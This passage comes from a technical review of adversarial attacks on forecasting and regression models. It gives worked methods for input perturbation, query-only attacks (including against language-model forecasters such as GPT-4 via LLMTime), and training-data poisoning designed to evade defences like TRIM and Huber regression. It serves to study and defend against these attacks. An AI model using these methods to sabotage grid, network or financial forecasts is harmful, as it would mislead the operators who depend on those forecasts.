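Here x′ is the altered input, y′ the target series and 𝓕 the normalized Fourier transform. Each loss has one part that keeps the altered input close to the original and one that draws the forecast towards the target. (One equation in the paper compares the new forecast's frequencies with those of the old forecast, which would hold the forecast in place. The paper's algorithm uses the target, as here.)

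The experiments used six public datasets and two models, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear, each predicting 96 steps. Each attack could change the normalized data by at most 0.25. The table shows PatchTST's mean absolute distance from the target on three of the datasets. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly readings from electricity transformers.

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | *Fre-CW* |
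|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

*Fre-CW* came closest to the target on all six datasets and with both models. But the frequency loss added little, reducing the distance to the target by between 0.001 and 0.016 compared with the Carlini-Wagner version without it.

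A bigger problem is that the target was the true future plus 10 percent, which no attacker could know in advance. The target was also so close to the truth that most of the distance in the "no attack" column is ordinary forecasting error. On ETTh1, the undisturbed forecast was 0.420 from the target and 0.405 from the truth. On ETTh2, the undisturbed forecast was 0.336 from the truth, while the attacked forecast was only 0.250 from the target. The attack may therefore have made many forecasts more accurate by using knowledge of the future. A target built from the model's own forecast would have been a fairer test.

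### Forecasts that come with probabilities

Some forecasters output a probability distribution instead of a single number, so that users can see how uncertain the prediction is. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) were the first to attack such models, in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*. For each future step, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, draws a random value from that distribution, and feeds the value back in as if it had been observed before moving to the next step. Repeating the whole forecast many times gives many possible futures, which the user averages over to estimate quantities such as demand 18 hours ahead or the expected payoff of a share option.

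The attacker wants to move that average towards a target t while keeping the change small:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\| + c\cdot\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)\mid x+\delta],\, t\big)$$

χ is the quantity of interest, Y the random future, φ a measure of distance and c a constant that sets how much the target counts. The difficulty is the gradient. The average depends on random draws, and it isn't obvious what the slope of a random draw would be.

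Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two methods. The score-function estimator keeps the drawn values fixed and calculates how a change in the input would alter each one's likelihood. It works, but its estimates are very noisy. Suppose the model predicts a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker wants to know how fast the expected value rises with the mean. The correct answer is 1, but a draw of 105 gives an estimate of 21 and a draw of 95 gives −19, so the attacker needs a great many draws to get a reliable average.

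The reparametrization estimator separates the randomness from the model. It first draws a number η from a standard normal distribution, then computes the future value as

$$y = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\eta$$

where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation. With η held fixed, y is an ordinary function of the input and has an ordinary slope. If η is 0.4, the drawn value is 100 + 5 × 0.4 = 102. An input change that raises the mean to 101 and the standard deviation to 5.5 moves the same draw to 103.2. That value goes into the next step, so the gradient can follow one possible future from beginning to end. In the example above, every draw now gives exactly the correct answer of 1.

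In a test on US share prices, the attacker tried to swap "buy" and "sell" signals, and at one size limit reparametrization succeeded in 16 percent more cases. In the electricity test, the model used 168 hours of consumption to predict the next 24. The attack aimed to move the forecast for the eighteenth hour 50 percent up or down from the model's own prediction, so it didn't require knowledge of future consumption. With a size limit of 1.0, it lowered that forecast by at least 20 percent in 70 percent of cases. Many of the lowered forecasts barely changed in the first few hours, so an operator who checked them against the first actual readings would not have noticed the attack.

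*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends the attack to any chosen set of future steps, such as all the evening hours, so the target can be a list of values instead of a single one.

### What "imperceptible" means for a series

Papers on forecasting attacks often describe their changes to the inputs as imperceptible. The word comes from image research and fits poorly here, because people are bad at judging a time series by eye and in many systems nobody looks at the inputs.

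The size limits are also larger than the word "imperceptible" implies. Mode and Hoque use it for their changes, but if they scaled their data to run from 0 to 1, as their share prices suggest, their limit of 0.2 is a fifth of the range. The sizes in Dang-Nhu and colleagues' share price tests are easier to interpret because they measure each change relative to the price. A total size of 0.016 was enough to make a simulated trading strategy lose money, and could be a change of 1.6 percent to one price or 0.16 percent to each of 100 prices. If their electricity test used the same measure, however, its limit of 1.0 would allow a change of 7.7 percent to each of the 168 readings.

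Even a small change can have a suspicious shape. Govindarajulu and colleagues found that in longer windows their changes contained more high-frequency movement than the original data, and they suggest that a simple frequency check could detect it. This movement can arise when a model's weights alternate in sign, as in the linear example, where the best attack goes up, down and up again. *Fre-CW* penalizes changes to the input's frequencies, and in one plotted example its altered series has fewer small spikes than the plain Carlini-Wagner version, but the paper does not test the attack against a detector.

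A change can also be large by any norm and still look natural. Yoon and colleagues argue that norms don't capture changes involving time, periodicity or season. For instance, a one-hour clock error would change the California forecast's value for hour 19 by 1,895 megawatts, but the curve would keep its normal shape.

Data with several channels allow stricter checks. In the household dataset, active power, reactive power, voltage and current are physically related, so an attack that changes each of them separately may produce a combination that no real house could. A program could detect such a combination even if each reading looked normal on its own.

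On the other hand, more channels give an attacker more places to hide changes. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, show that an attacker can shift the forecast for one series without altering that series. The attack first uses PGD to find changes to the other channels. It then keeps only the changes to the few channels with the largest total change and restores the rest. A second version picks the channels partly at random, which makes the pattern harder to recognize. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who distorts a share price forecast by trading in other shares. Checking only the target share's history would not reveal this attack.

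A claim that a change is imperceptible is hard to assess without knowing which check the change has to pass. A limit on the size of each change accounts for only the simplest kind of check, in which a program compares each new reading with the value it predicted.

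## Attacks on live data and on models reached only by queries

Most of the attacks described so far compute new changes for each input window and assume the attacker can alter any reading in it. This is usually impossible on a live stream. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) lists three obstacles: neighbouring windows share readings, the attacker can't go back and alter readings the model has already used, and the future values are still unknown.

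The linear model from the previous section shows why shared readings matter. It multiplies the latest value by 1.4, the one before it by −0.6 and the oldest by 0.2, and the attacker may change each value by at most 1. Hour 3 appears in three windows, in a different position each time.

| Forecast for | Hours the model reads | Weight on hour 3 | Change to hour 3 that raises this forecast most |
|---|---|---|---|
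| Hour 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | +1 |
| Hour 5 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Hour 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.2 | +1 |

The record can hold only one value for hour 3. Raising it by 1 raises the forecast for hour 4 by 1.4, lowers the forecast for hour 5 by 0.6, and raises the forecast for hour 6 by 0.2. An attacker who wants every forecast to be too high can do no better than raise every reading by 1. This raises each forecast by 1.0, compared with 2.2 when the attacker could change each window separately.

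The size of this loss depends on the attacker's aim. Alternately raising and lowering the readings moves the forecasts up by 2.2 one hour and down by 2.2 the next, because this model's weights also alternate in sign. That suits an attacker who only wants large errors, but not one who wants the grid short of power all evening.

A stricter limit is that the attacker can alter only the newest reading and has to accept how that affects later forecasts. By the time the model forecasts hour 5, it has already seen the reading for hour 3, and changing that reading afterward would be a clear sign of tampering.

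### One change per time point

In February 2026 Su and colleagues proposed "temporally unified" perturbations, which give each time point a single change that stays the same in every window. To find the direction of that change, they add up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

$$g_t=\sum_{i\,:\,t\,\in\,\text{window } i}\nabla_{v_t}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

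Here v_t is the reading at time t, and δ_i is the part of the shared series of changes that falls in window i. For an attacker who wants to raise every forecast of the linear model, the sum for hour 3 is 1.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.0, which is positive, so the reading should go up. The attack changes the reading at every time point by a small step in the direction given by that point's sum, then recomputes the gradients and repeats. A momentum term carries over part of the previous direction. Each round computes one gradient per window, so the attack takes about as much computation as PGD.

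Su and colleagues tested the method on three datasets (ETTh1, Electricity and Traffic, which records how full roads are) and four models, each of which used 96 hours of data to predict the next 96. The attack could change each reading by up to 10 percent. They applied the same rule to eight earlier attacks by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each time point. The new attack raised the average MSE by 10.9 percent on ETTh1, 25.7 percent on Electricity and 9.5 percent on Traffic. The best of the earlier attacks raised it by 6.4, 8.4 and 3.1 percent.

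These effects are small for a 10 percent change, and a further test shows how much the rule weakens attacks. On the Traffic data, FGSM raised the error of TimesNet, a convolutional model, by 85.9 percent when each window could have its own changes, but by only 3.8 percent under the rule. The 3.8 percent figure exaggerates the rule's effect, because conflicting changes were combined by picking among them at random, which is a poor method. The attack designed for the rule raised the error by 15.5 percent, less than a fifth of the unrestricted effect.

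Even this attack could not run on a live stream, because it uses the whole test series and the true future values. With 96-hour windows and horizons, the change to a single reading depends on data from up to 191 hours (almost eight days) later, which only someone altering a finished record would have.

### Choosing when to attack

In *INTARG* (April 2026), the attacker has full knowledge of the model but sees only a buffer of recent data and may interfere at no more than about one time step in ten. The target is a small convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one minute ahead. With each forecast, the system computes a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. When a new interval is among the widest 10 percent of recent intervals, the attacker alters the input using FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum. The width threshold moves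 with the data, so the share of attacked steps stays roughly constant.

The reported 2.42-fold increase in error compares two attacks, not an attacked forecast with an untouched one. The rival attack altered about the same share of steps but did not use the intervals. In tests on 25 houses in Texas, with BIM and a limit of 0.05 on data scaled from 0 to 1, the RMSE was 0.241 for *INTARG* and 0.100 for the rival. Both values cover only the steps under attack, so the error over a whole day would grow much less. The advantage shrinks when the attacker can make larger changes. On a separate household dataset, BIM with a limit of 0.15 gave an RMSE of 0.310 for *INTARG* and 0.287 for the rival.

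The comparison has a more basic problem. The paper treats a wide interval as high confidence, but a wide interval normally means the model is unsure. If so, the attack picks moments when consumption is hard to predict, such as peaks, and errors there would be larger than average even without an attack. The paper gives no unattacked error for those moments, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the attack's timing rather than from errors that would have occurred anyway.

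The selective attacks were harder to detect. On the household data, a detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.434 for the rival to 0.248 with BIM at the smallest limit. But *INTARG* leaves the input clean at every step it doesn't select, although that input shares most of its readings with one it may have altered a minute earlier. An attacker would therefore have to intercept the data on the way to the model, since a falsified meter reading would stay in the window. (Preparing one reusable change in advance also saves time, and the section on finance describes an attack of this kind on trading models.)

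### Guessing the future before acting

Miermont and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for all three obstacles. The model they attack uses the last six traffic measurements to forecast how much capacity a mobile network should reserve for the next time interval. The attacker can change only the current measurement, raising or lowering it by a fixed amount. Extra traffic from the attacker's own phones would raise it, and disconnecting phones that normally send data constantly would lower it.

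At each step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value using a separate forecasting model. The attacker then queries the target model with the current measurement unchanged, raised and lowered, and chooses the option that puts the forecast furthest from that estimate. A poor estimate can lead the attacker to push the forecast in the wrong direction, making it more accurate.

The main test used traffic from 25 areas of central Milan in ten-minute intervals. Miermont and colleagues measured the damage with a cost function that assigns at least 1 to any shortfall in capacity and assigns a surplus roughly its own size on the scaled traffic data. Changes equal to 10 percent of peak traffic raised the average cost about 2.4-fold, from 0.13 to 0.31, and raised the share of intervals with too little capacity from 2.9 to 10.5 percent. An attacker who knew the future traffic could have raised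 the average cost 3.1-fold. Changes in random directions did less harm than the attack.

The attack raised the cost less on hourly data from 30 base stations, from 0.13 to 0.23. It shifted the forecasts by a similar amount in both tests (about 21 percent in Milan and 17 percent at the base stations), but many of the Milan forecasts had been only slightly above the actual traffic, so a small reduction put them below it.

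These results are probably close to the best case for an attacker, because the estimates of future traffic had no systematic error. Miermont and colleagues did not use a real forecasting model, but added random noise to the true future values to match the accuracy of published models. The effect was strongest on the next forecast and faded over the following five as the altered readings left the window.

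The altered data could also be used in the next round of training. Models trained on it did worse on clean data, but the most precisely aimed changes did the least harm. When the changes were 20 percent of peak traffic, training on randomly directed ones raised the cost by 0.25, while training on those aimed with the better estimates raised it by only 0.02. An attack that works well on live inputs may therefore be a poor way to poison a model.

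### Finding the gradient through queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model can build the changes on a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. This is unreliable against forecasting models. In the unrestricted test by Su and colleagues, the FGSM changes that raised TimesNet's error by 85.9 percent raised the error of three other models by an average of only 0.2 percent, and one of the three became 3 percent more accurate. The unified changes carried over better. On the Electricity data, those built on one model raised the others' error by 8.0 percent on average. Adding up the gradients from many windows seems to pick out weaknesses that different models share.

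The alternative is to query the target itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that nudges one reading at a time and measures the effect:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta_i}\approx\frac{g(\delta+\mu u_i)-g(\delta)}{\mu}$$

Here g is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, μ is a small number, and u_i is a change of 1 to reading i alone. (Their version divides by 2μ, which halves every slope without changing any direction.) Raising the readings of the three-value linear model by 0.1, one at a time, changes its forecast by 0.14, −0.06 and 0.02. Dividing by 0.1 gives the weights 1.4, −0.6 and 0.2, so four queries reveal the whole model.

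A 168-hour window requires 169 queries for each gradient, or 1,690 for a ten-step attack. A one-week window of the Electricity data contains 53,928 numbers, so a single gradient takes almost 54,000 queries. Xiao, Yang and colleagues also object in *Learn from Adversarial Examples* that such attacks have to keep querying the target, which takes more resources as the model and the data grow. Whether the number of queries matters depends on access. An outsider may be able to send thousands of queries an hour to a public forecasting service but none to a grid operator's internal model.

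Random search, the second method that Zhang and colleagues used, needs fewer queries. It picks a direction at random, tries a small step along it, and keeps the step if the attack improves. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that also fails, it picks another direction. A direction can be a change to a single reading or a slow wave across the whole window, which changes many readings at once.

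*TSFAdv* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, uses a related idea called natural evolution strategies. The attacker randomly disturbs the whole window many times and averages the disturbances, giving more weight to those that made the forecast worse. This average approximates the gradient. *TSFAdv* concentrates the search on the frequencies to which forecasting models are most sensitive, and changes the strength and timing of the waves at those frequencies. It works within a limit of 200 queries. An attacker who nudged one reading at a time could estimate only two gradients of a 96-value window with that many queries.

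Across seven model designs, *TSFAdv* reports median gains, presumably over rival attacks, of 38.78 percent in dynamic time warping and 26.47 percent in the error of the forecast's slopes. Dynamic time warping compares the shapes of two curves after stretching or squeezing them in time to fit each other. Neither measure converts directly into megawatts or money, but both register a forecast that rises when it should fall, which an average error can understate.

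### Language models as forecasters

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked eight models through queries alone. Four used LLMTime, which writes the readings as digits and has a language model continue the text. The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, all long since superseded. The other four were Time-LLM, which adapts GPT-2 to time series; TimeGPT, which learned from time series rather than text; and iTransformer and TimesNet, two ordinary forecasters trained on each dataset.

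The attack tries to make the forecast resemble random noise, which avoids the need to know the true future. It adds a small random signal θ to the input and measures whether the forecast moves closer to the target y′:

$$g=\frac{\mathcal{L}(f(x+\theta),y')-\mathcal{L}(f(x),y')}{\theta}$$

The attack then changes every reading by the full limit, up or down, according to the sign of g. The numerator is a single number, so the signs of g either match those of θ or are all reversed. The attack therefore only chooses between one random pattern and its opposite. This choice controls the direction of the forecast error but does not make it larger. In the 168-hour linear model of the previous section, a random pattern typically moved the forecast by 0.65 times the limit, while the best pattern moved it by 8.4 times the limit. One pass needs only two queries, and Liu and colleagues state no overall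 query budget.

They tested the attack on five datasets, with models that predicted 48 values from 96 input values. Each reading could change by 2 percent of the dataset's mean. The table compares the increase in MSE from the attack with the increase from random noise of the same strength, for four of the models on three of the datasets.

| Model | ETTh1, noise | ETTh1, attack | Istanbul traffic, noise | Istanbul traffic, attack | Exchange rates, noise | Exchange rates, attack |
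|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 7% | 17% | 10% | 76% | 15% | 70% |
| TimeGPT | 0% | 2% | −2% | 1% | 29% | 126% |
| iTransformer | 1% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 29% | 44% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 11% | 1% | 5% | 16% | 11% |

The attack gave a higher MSE than noise in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly higher. It gave the same MSE in two and a lower one in four. The largest increases include those on the exchange-rate data, where a 2 percent change is not small because major currencies seldom move that much in a day.

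Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than ordinary ones. The GPT-4 results support this, but TimeGPT was barely affected on two of the three datasets in the table. Liu and colleagues consider retraining such large models on attacked inputs too expensive and suggest filtering the data first. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* proposes a detector of attacked inputs for these models. The section on defending against changed inputs covers it.

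### Does pretraining help?

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TS-Fault* that models pretrained on many kinds of series cope worse than other models with some kinds of damaged data. Their benchmark simulates faults such as broken sensors and missing data, not attacks, and measures how much they harm the forecasts of 21 models on six energy and weather datasets. Three of the models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, are pretrained.

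The benchmark tests four kinds of fault. In one of the two mildest, a short disturbance hits one series; in the other, several series stop moving together as they normally do. In the third kind, the series switches to a new trend and rhythm while blocks of readings go missing. In the fourth, a faulty sensor distorts other series that depend on it. The benchmark places each fault in the part of the input window that matters most for the forecast, and always compares the forecast with the true, undamaged future values.

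The table shows results for seven of the models. The faulted MSE is an average over all four kinds of fault, and the last two columns give the median increase in error for two of those kinds.

| Model | Clean MSE | Faulted MSE | Short disturbance | New trend with missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 0% | 27,400% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0% | 9% |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 6% | 15,300% |
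| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 11% | 38,000% |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 8% | 87,200% |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 3% | 69,000% |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 2% | 45,800% |

TimesFM had the second-lowest clean MSE of all 21 models, while Chronos and Moirai came 11th and 13th. On data with faults, the three pretrained models had the highest average errors and the largest increases relative to their clean errors. But by the median increase in error over all the tests, iTransformer came last, TimesFM 18th and Moirai 10th. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54.

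Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions about rhythm and smoothness, which lead to poor forecasts when a fault changes those features. The test also penalizes models that continue a new trend created by a fault in the recent data, because the true future still follows the old trend. The LSTM may have done well largely because its internal values are bounded, so extreme inputs could not pull its forecast very far.

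The faults are also far larger than the changes in an input attack. A forecast that repeats the last reading had a typical error (RMSE) of about 1.1 on clean data and 11.4 on faulted data, so the faults must often have moved that reading by many times the normal forecasting error. The pretrained models did no worse than many of the others on the short disturbance, which is the fault most like an input attack.

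Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets, both with full access to the models and through queries, and found that small changes to the input could reverse a trend or make a forecast drift. The most recent readings tended to be the most vulnerable, which puts live systems at risk because an attacker on a stream can still change those readings. Models seemed to hold up better if they had a sparse structure, in which only part of the network handles each input, or were pretrained on several tasks instead of forecasting alone. But all six models were pretrained, so the comparison can't show whether models trained from scratch on the same data would have held up better.

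## Poisoning the training data of regression models

The attacks in the last two sections alter the data that a finished model reads. In a poisoning attack, the false data go in before training, so the attacker has to work out how the victim's model will respond to them. Researchers write this as two nested problems:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}},\theta^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

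The attacker chooses false records D_p to maximize the fitted model's error 𝓛 on clean data D_val. The victim fits the parameters θ to both D_p and the genuine training data D_tr. The best fit θ* changes whenever a false record changes, so the attacker has to solve the victim's fitting problem together with their own.

### One obvious false point

Suppose the genuine data are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5). Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the mean squared error, fits the line y = x. An attacker adds one point at (5,0), and the fitted line becomes y = 1.25 + 0.375x. For x = 5, the model now predicts 3.125 instead of 5.

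The position of the false point matters as much as its value. A false point at (3,0), in the middle of the data, would lower the whole line by 0.5 but leave the slope at 1. At x = 5, each unit the attacker lowers the point reduces the slope by another 0.125. An attacker who cares only about damage therefore places the point at the edge of the data and gives it the most extreme value allowed.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a defence called TRIM, which requires the number of genuine points, n, as an input. It fits the model, keeps the n points with the smallest errors, refits to those, and repeats until the error stops falling. Suppose TRIM starts from the line above and keeps five points. The false point is 3.125 from the line, and the next farthest, (5,5), is 1.875 from it. TRIM therefore drops the false point, and the slope returns to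 1.

The published TRIM algorithm starts from a random subset instead, which can fail even in this example. Of the six ways to choose five starting points, five lead back to a slope of 1. The sixth leaves out (5,5), and the best line through the remaining points is flat, at y = 2. The point (5,5) is the farthest from that line, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops with a slope of 0, which is worse than using no defence.

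Jagielski and colleagues prove an error bound that applies only to a model fitted to the best possible subset of n points, which no known efficient method is certain to find. If r is the ratio of false to genuine points, the model's error is at most 1/(1 − r) times the clean training loss on at least one group containing a share 1 − r of the genuine points. For example, when r is 0.2, the error on such a group, which contains 80 percent of the genuine points, is at most 1.25 times the clean training loss.

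### Three less obvious false points

Now suppose the attacker adds three points at (5,3.5) instead of the one at (5,0). Without a defence the slope is 0.679. TRIM, again starting from the full fit and keeping five points, goes through these steps:

| Step | Points in the fit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | All eight | 0.679 |
| First refit | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and two false points | 0.578 |
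| Second refit | (1,1), (2,2) and all three false points | 0.586 |
| Third refit | No change | 0.586 |

The false points have pulled the first line towards themselves, so they are only 0.54 from it, while (4,4) is 0.64 away and (5,5) is 0.96 away. TRIM therefore discards (4,4) and (5,5), the two genuine points that were pulling the line upwards. The mean squared error over the five genuine points rises from 0.31 without the defence to 0.77 with it. Over the five points that TRIM kept, the error is only 0.018, so a defender who looked only at those would think the model excellent.

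In this example, the best subset is still the five genuine points, which fit a line perfectly, but TRIM's search fails to find it. Real data scatter around the line, so a tight cluster of false points can fit better than the genuine ones. Even a perfect search would then keep the cluster.

Two other defences work better on the first example than on the second. Huber regression, introduced in 1964, squares small errors as usual but counts errors above a threshold only in proportion to their size, which limits how much any distant point can affect the line. With a threshold of 1, it gives a slope of 0.8 in the first example. In the second, no point is more than 1 away from the line, so Huber regression gives the same slope as undefended regression, 0.679.

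SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, computes a gradient for each training point, which measures how strongly and in what direction the point pulls on the model's parameters. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the points whose gradients are most extreme along it. This removes the false point in the first example, but the genuine point (5,5) in the second.

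### Searching for the most damaging records

Real data have dozens or hundreds of input columns, so an attacker can't find the most damaging points by looking at a chart. Jagielski and colleagues instead used a gradient method adapted from attacks on classifiers. At the model's best fit, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If a false point moves slightly, the parameters have to change just enough to bring the gradient back to zero, and for linear models this condition gives the size of that change directly. (In the first example, it gives the 0.125 change in slope.) The attacker uses these rates of change to move the false points in small steps that increase the model's error, refitting the model along the way.

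The earlier attacks on classifiers gave each false record a wrong label and then adjusted only its inputs. Jagielski and colleagues adjusted the inputs and output together. They tested the attack on data about drug doses, loans and house prices, with false records making up 4 to 20 percent of the training data. At best, their attack produced 6.83 times the error of the method adapted from classifiers and 155.7 times the error of the clean model. It also changed one model's suggested warfarin doses by a median of 139 percent, as discussed in the section on healthcare.

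They also tried a cruder attack that needs only the mean and covariance of the training data and some queries to the model. It draws random records with that mean and covariance, rounds each input to the nearest end of its range, and sets the output to the end of its range farther from the model's prediction. Generating the false house-price records took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the optimized attack on ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The cruder attack usually did less damage, but in one case on the loan data it did 11 percent more.

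This shortcut fails against nonlinear models. When Müller and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the records this way, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Genuine records seldom have every input at an extreme, so the network can fit the false points there without disturbing its predictions elsewhere.

Their own attack, Flip, keeps the inputs realistic. The attacker takes records from a similar data set, picks those whose outputs can be moved furthest, and moves each output to the far end of the allowed range. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of its type. Flip produced the warfarin results described earlier. Across 26 data sets, adding 4 percent poisoned records doubled the mean squared error of most of the seven models.

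Huber regression was one of the exceptions. On the warfarin data, its mean error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Yet Jagielski and colleagues had found it useless against their own attack. On the house-price data, using it made a ridge model's error 3.28 times as large as with no defence. The two results probably differ because the attacks use different inputs. Flip combines ordinary inputs with extreme outputs, which produces large errors that Huber regression can limit. A record with unusual inputs can pull the model so close to itself that the record's error looks small.

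*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack called Nopt as stronger than that of Jagielski and colleagues. Nopt aims to increase the model's error over the whole training set, including the false records, and by this measure it did between 1.2 and 4 times as well as the earlier attack on four data sets. But this measure includes the model's errors on the false records themselves. For instance, adding (3,0) to the five genuine points produces a mean squared error of 1.25 over all six points but only 0.25 over the genuine ones. Nopt's larger numbers therefore don't show that the models it poisons would make worse predictions on new data.

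### Improving on TRIM

A defender rarely knows how many records are false. If TRIM removes too few, some false records stay, and if it removes too many, it discards useful data. Müller and colleagues therefore run TRIM with several guesses and track the training error. As the guess increases, the error drops steeply while false records remain and then levels off. Their version, iTrim, chooses the first guess after which the error barely changes. On the warfarin data with 2 percent false records, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the same as the 8.49 on clean data.

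This works when the false records stand out. In the first example above, the training error falls from 2.60 to 0 when TRIM drops one point, and stays at 0 when it drops a second. In the second example, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02 as TRIM drops one, two and three points. The error does not clearly level off, and most of the points TRIM drops are genuine.

Wen and colleagues took another route with a defence called Proda. It draws many small random groups of records and fits a model to each. For each model it then finds the n closest records, refits to those, and finally keeps the set with the lowest error. The idea is that at least one of the small groups will probably be free of false records. If a share q of the data is false and each group has γ records, the chance that all β groups contain a false one is

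$$\big(1-(1-q)^{\gamma}\big)^{\beta}$$

If 20 percent of the records are false, drawing 38 groups of six records reduces the chance that every group contains a false record to below 1 in 100,000. But each group must have more records than the data have input columns. Reaching the same chance with groups of 50 requires about 807,000 groups, and the full house-price data, with about 275 columns, would require more than 10²⁷. Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only the first three to eight columns of each data set.

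Proda's reported results look almost too good. On bike-hire data, the error after Proda was about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.015 for the clean data. No model predicts real bike hire that well. The error seems to cover only the records Proda kept, and the second example shows how misleading such an error can be.

In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) give each record a weight instead of keeping or dropping it. They estimate how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a record. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet, so the growth rate gives a local dimension. They then divide the average dimension of a record's neighbours by the record's own. False records tend to have a higher ratio, so the defence gives records with high ratios less weight in training,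 without needing to know how many records are false.

The table shows how each defence changed the error of a ridge model under the stronger of two optimized attacks, averaged over poisoning rates up to 20 percent. A negative number means the defence reduced the error. RANSAC, an older method, fits models to random subsets of the data and keeps the one that fits the most points.

| Data set (input columns) | Local dimension | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
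|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (274) | −67% | −38% | +53% | +100% |
| Radio transmitters, simulated (111) | 0% | +32% | +20% | +29% |
| Loans (88) | −12% | −2% | +33% | +22% |
| Power grid stability, simulated (12) | −3% | −7% | −6% | −7% |
| Computer performance (6) | −76% | −86% | −70% | −36% |

All four defences helped when the data had few columns, but RANSAC and Huber regression did harm when it had many. The local-dimension method was the safest choice overall, although Weerasinghe and colleagues tested it only against attacks that were not designed to avoid detection.

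TRIM did much worse here than in 2018, when Jagielski and colleagues reported errors within 1 percent of the clean model's. Weerasinghe and colleagues found a likely reason in the published code. The code added the false records after the genuine ones and started TRIM on the first n rows, which were exactly the genuine data. Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM. Müller and colleagues also shuffled theirs and still found TRIM effective against Flip, so it works against records with obviously wrong outputs. But the 2018 figures probably overstate how well it works against optimized attacks.

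### Trading damage for concealment

All these attackers tried to do as much damage as possible. A defender who notices the attack may throw out the whole training set, so a sensible attacker would accept less damage for a better chance of staying hidden. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, from January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues put both aims into one formula:

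$$\max_{D_p}\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}},\theta^*)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}(D_p)$$

The victim fits θ* as before. 𝓡 is the risk of detection, and the attacker sets the weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacker optimizes only for damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly for concealment.

To measure the risk, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues start from the line that fits the clean data and draw two parallel lines, one standard deviation σ of the clean errors above it and one the same distance below. The risk is the false points' error relative to the upper line multiplied by their error relative to the lower one. For a single point at distance d from the clean line, it is proportional to

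$$(d^2-\sigma^2)^2$$

A point at distance σ has a risk of 0, one at 2σ has a risk of 9σ⁴, and one at 3σ has a risk of 64σ⁴. The formula therefore favors false points near distance σ, where many genuine points also lie. A point exactly on the clean line has a risk of σ⁴, although nobody would suspect it. This penalty is useful to the attacker because points on the clean line would do no damage.

Damage and risk can differ in scale by orders of magnitude. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that without a correction, the risk term dominated as soon as α fell below 1, and the false points jumped from far outside the data to the middle of it. They therefore divide each term by a reference value, so that the points move inwards gradually as α falls. The attack optimizes the points in batches. It finds the gradient by training the model for a limited number of steps and tracing the effect of each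 false point back through those steps. This method also works for neural networks.

The experiments used four data sets: loan interest rates (3,361 training records), heart disease (1,599), Boston house prices (253) and the energy use of household appliances (9,868). The share of false records ranged from 0 to 45 percent, and each result is an average over ten random splits of the data. All four tests used linear regression, and the loan and heart disease tests also used a small neural network. For each defence, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the gain, the percentage by which it reduces the model's error compared with no defence under the same attack. In the second example above, TRIM's gain would be −148 percent.

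Without a defence, the aggressive attacks did the most damage, as expected. Some defences helped against them only when a small share of the training data was poisoned, for instance below 15 percent, and did harm above that. Against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1), most defences made the results worse. Huber regression did poorly at every setting on all data sets except the appliances data. The results for neural networks were worse overall.

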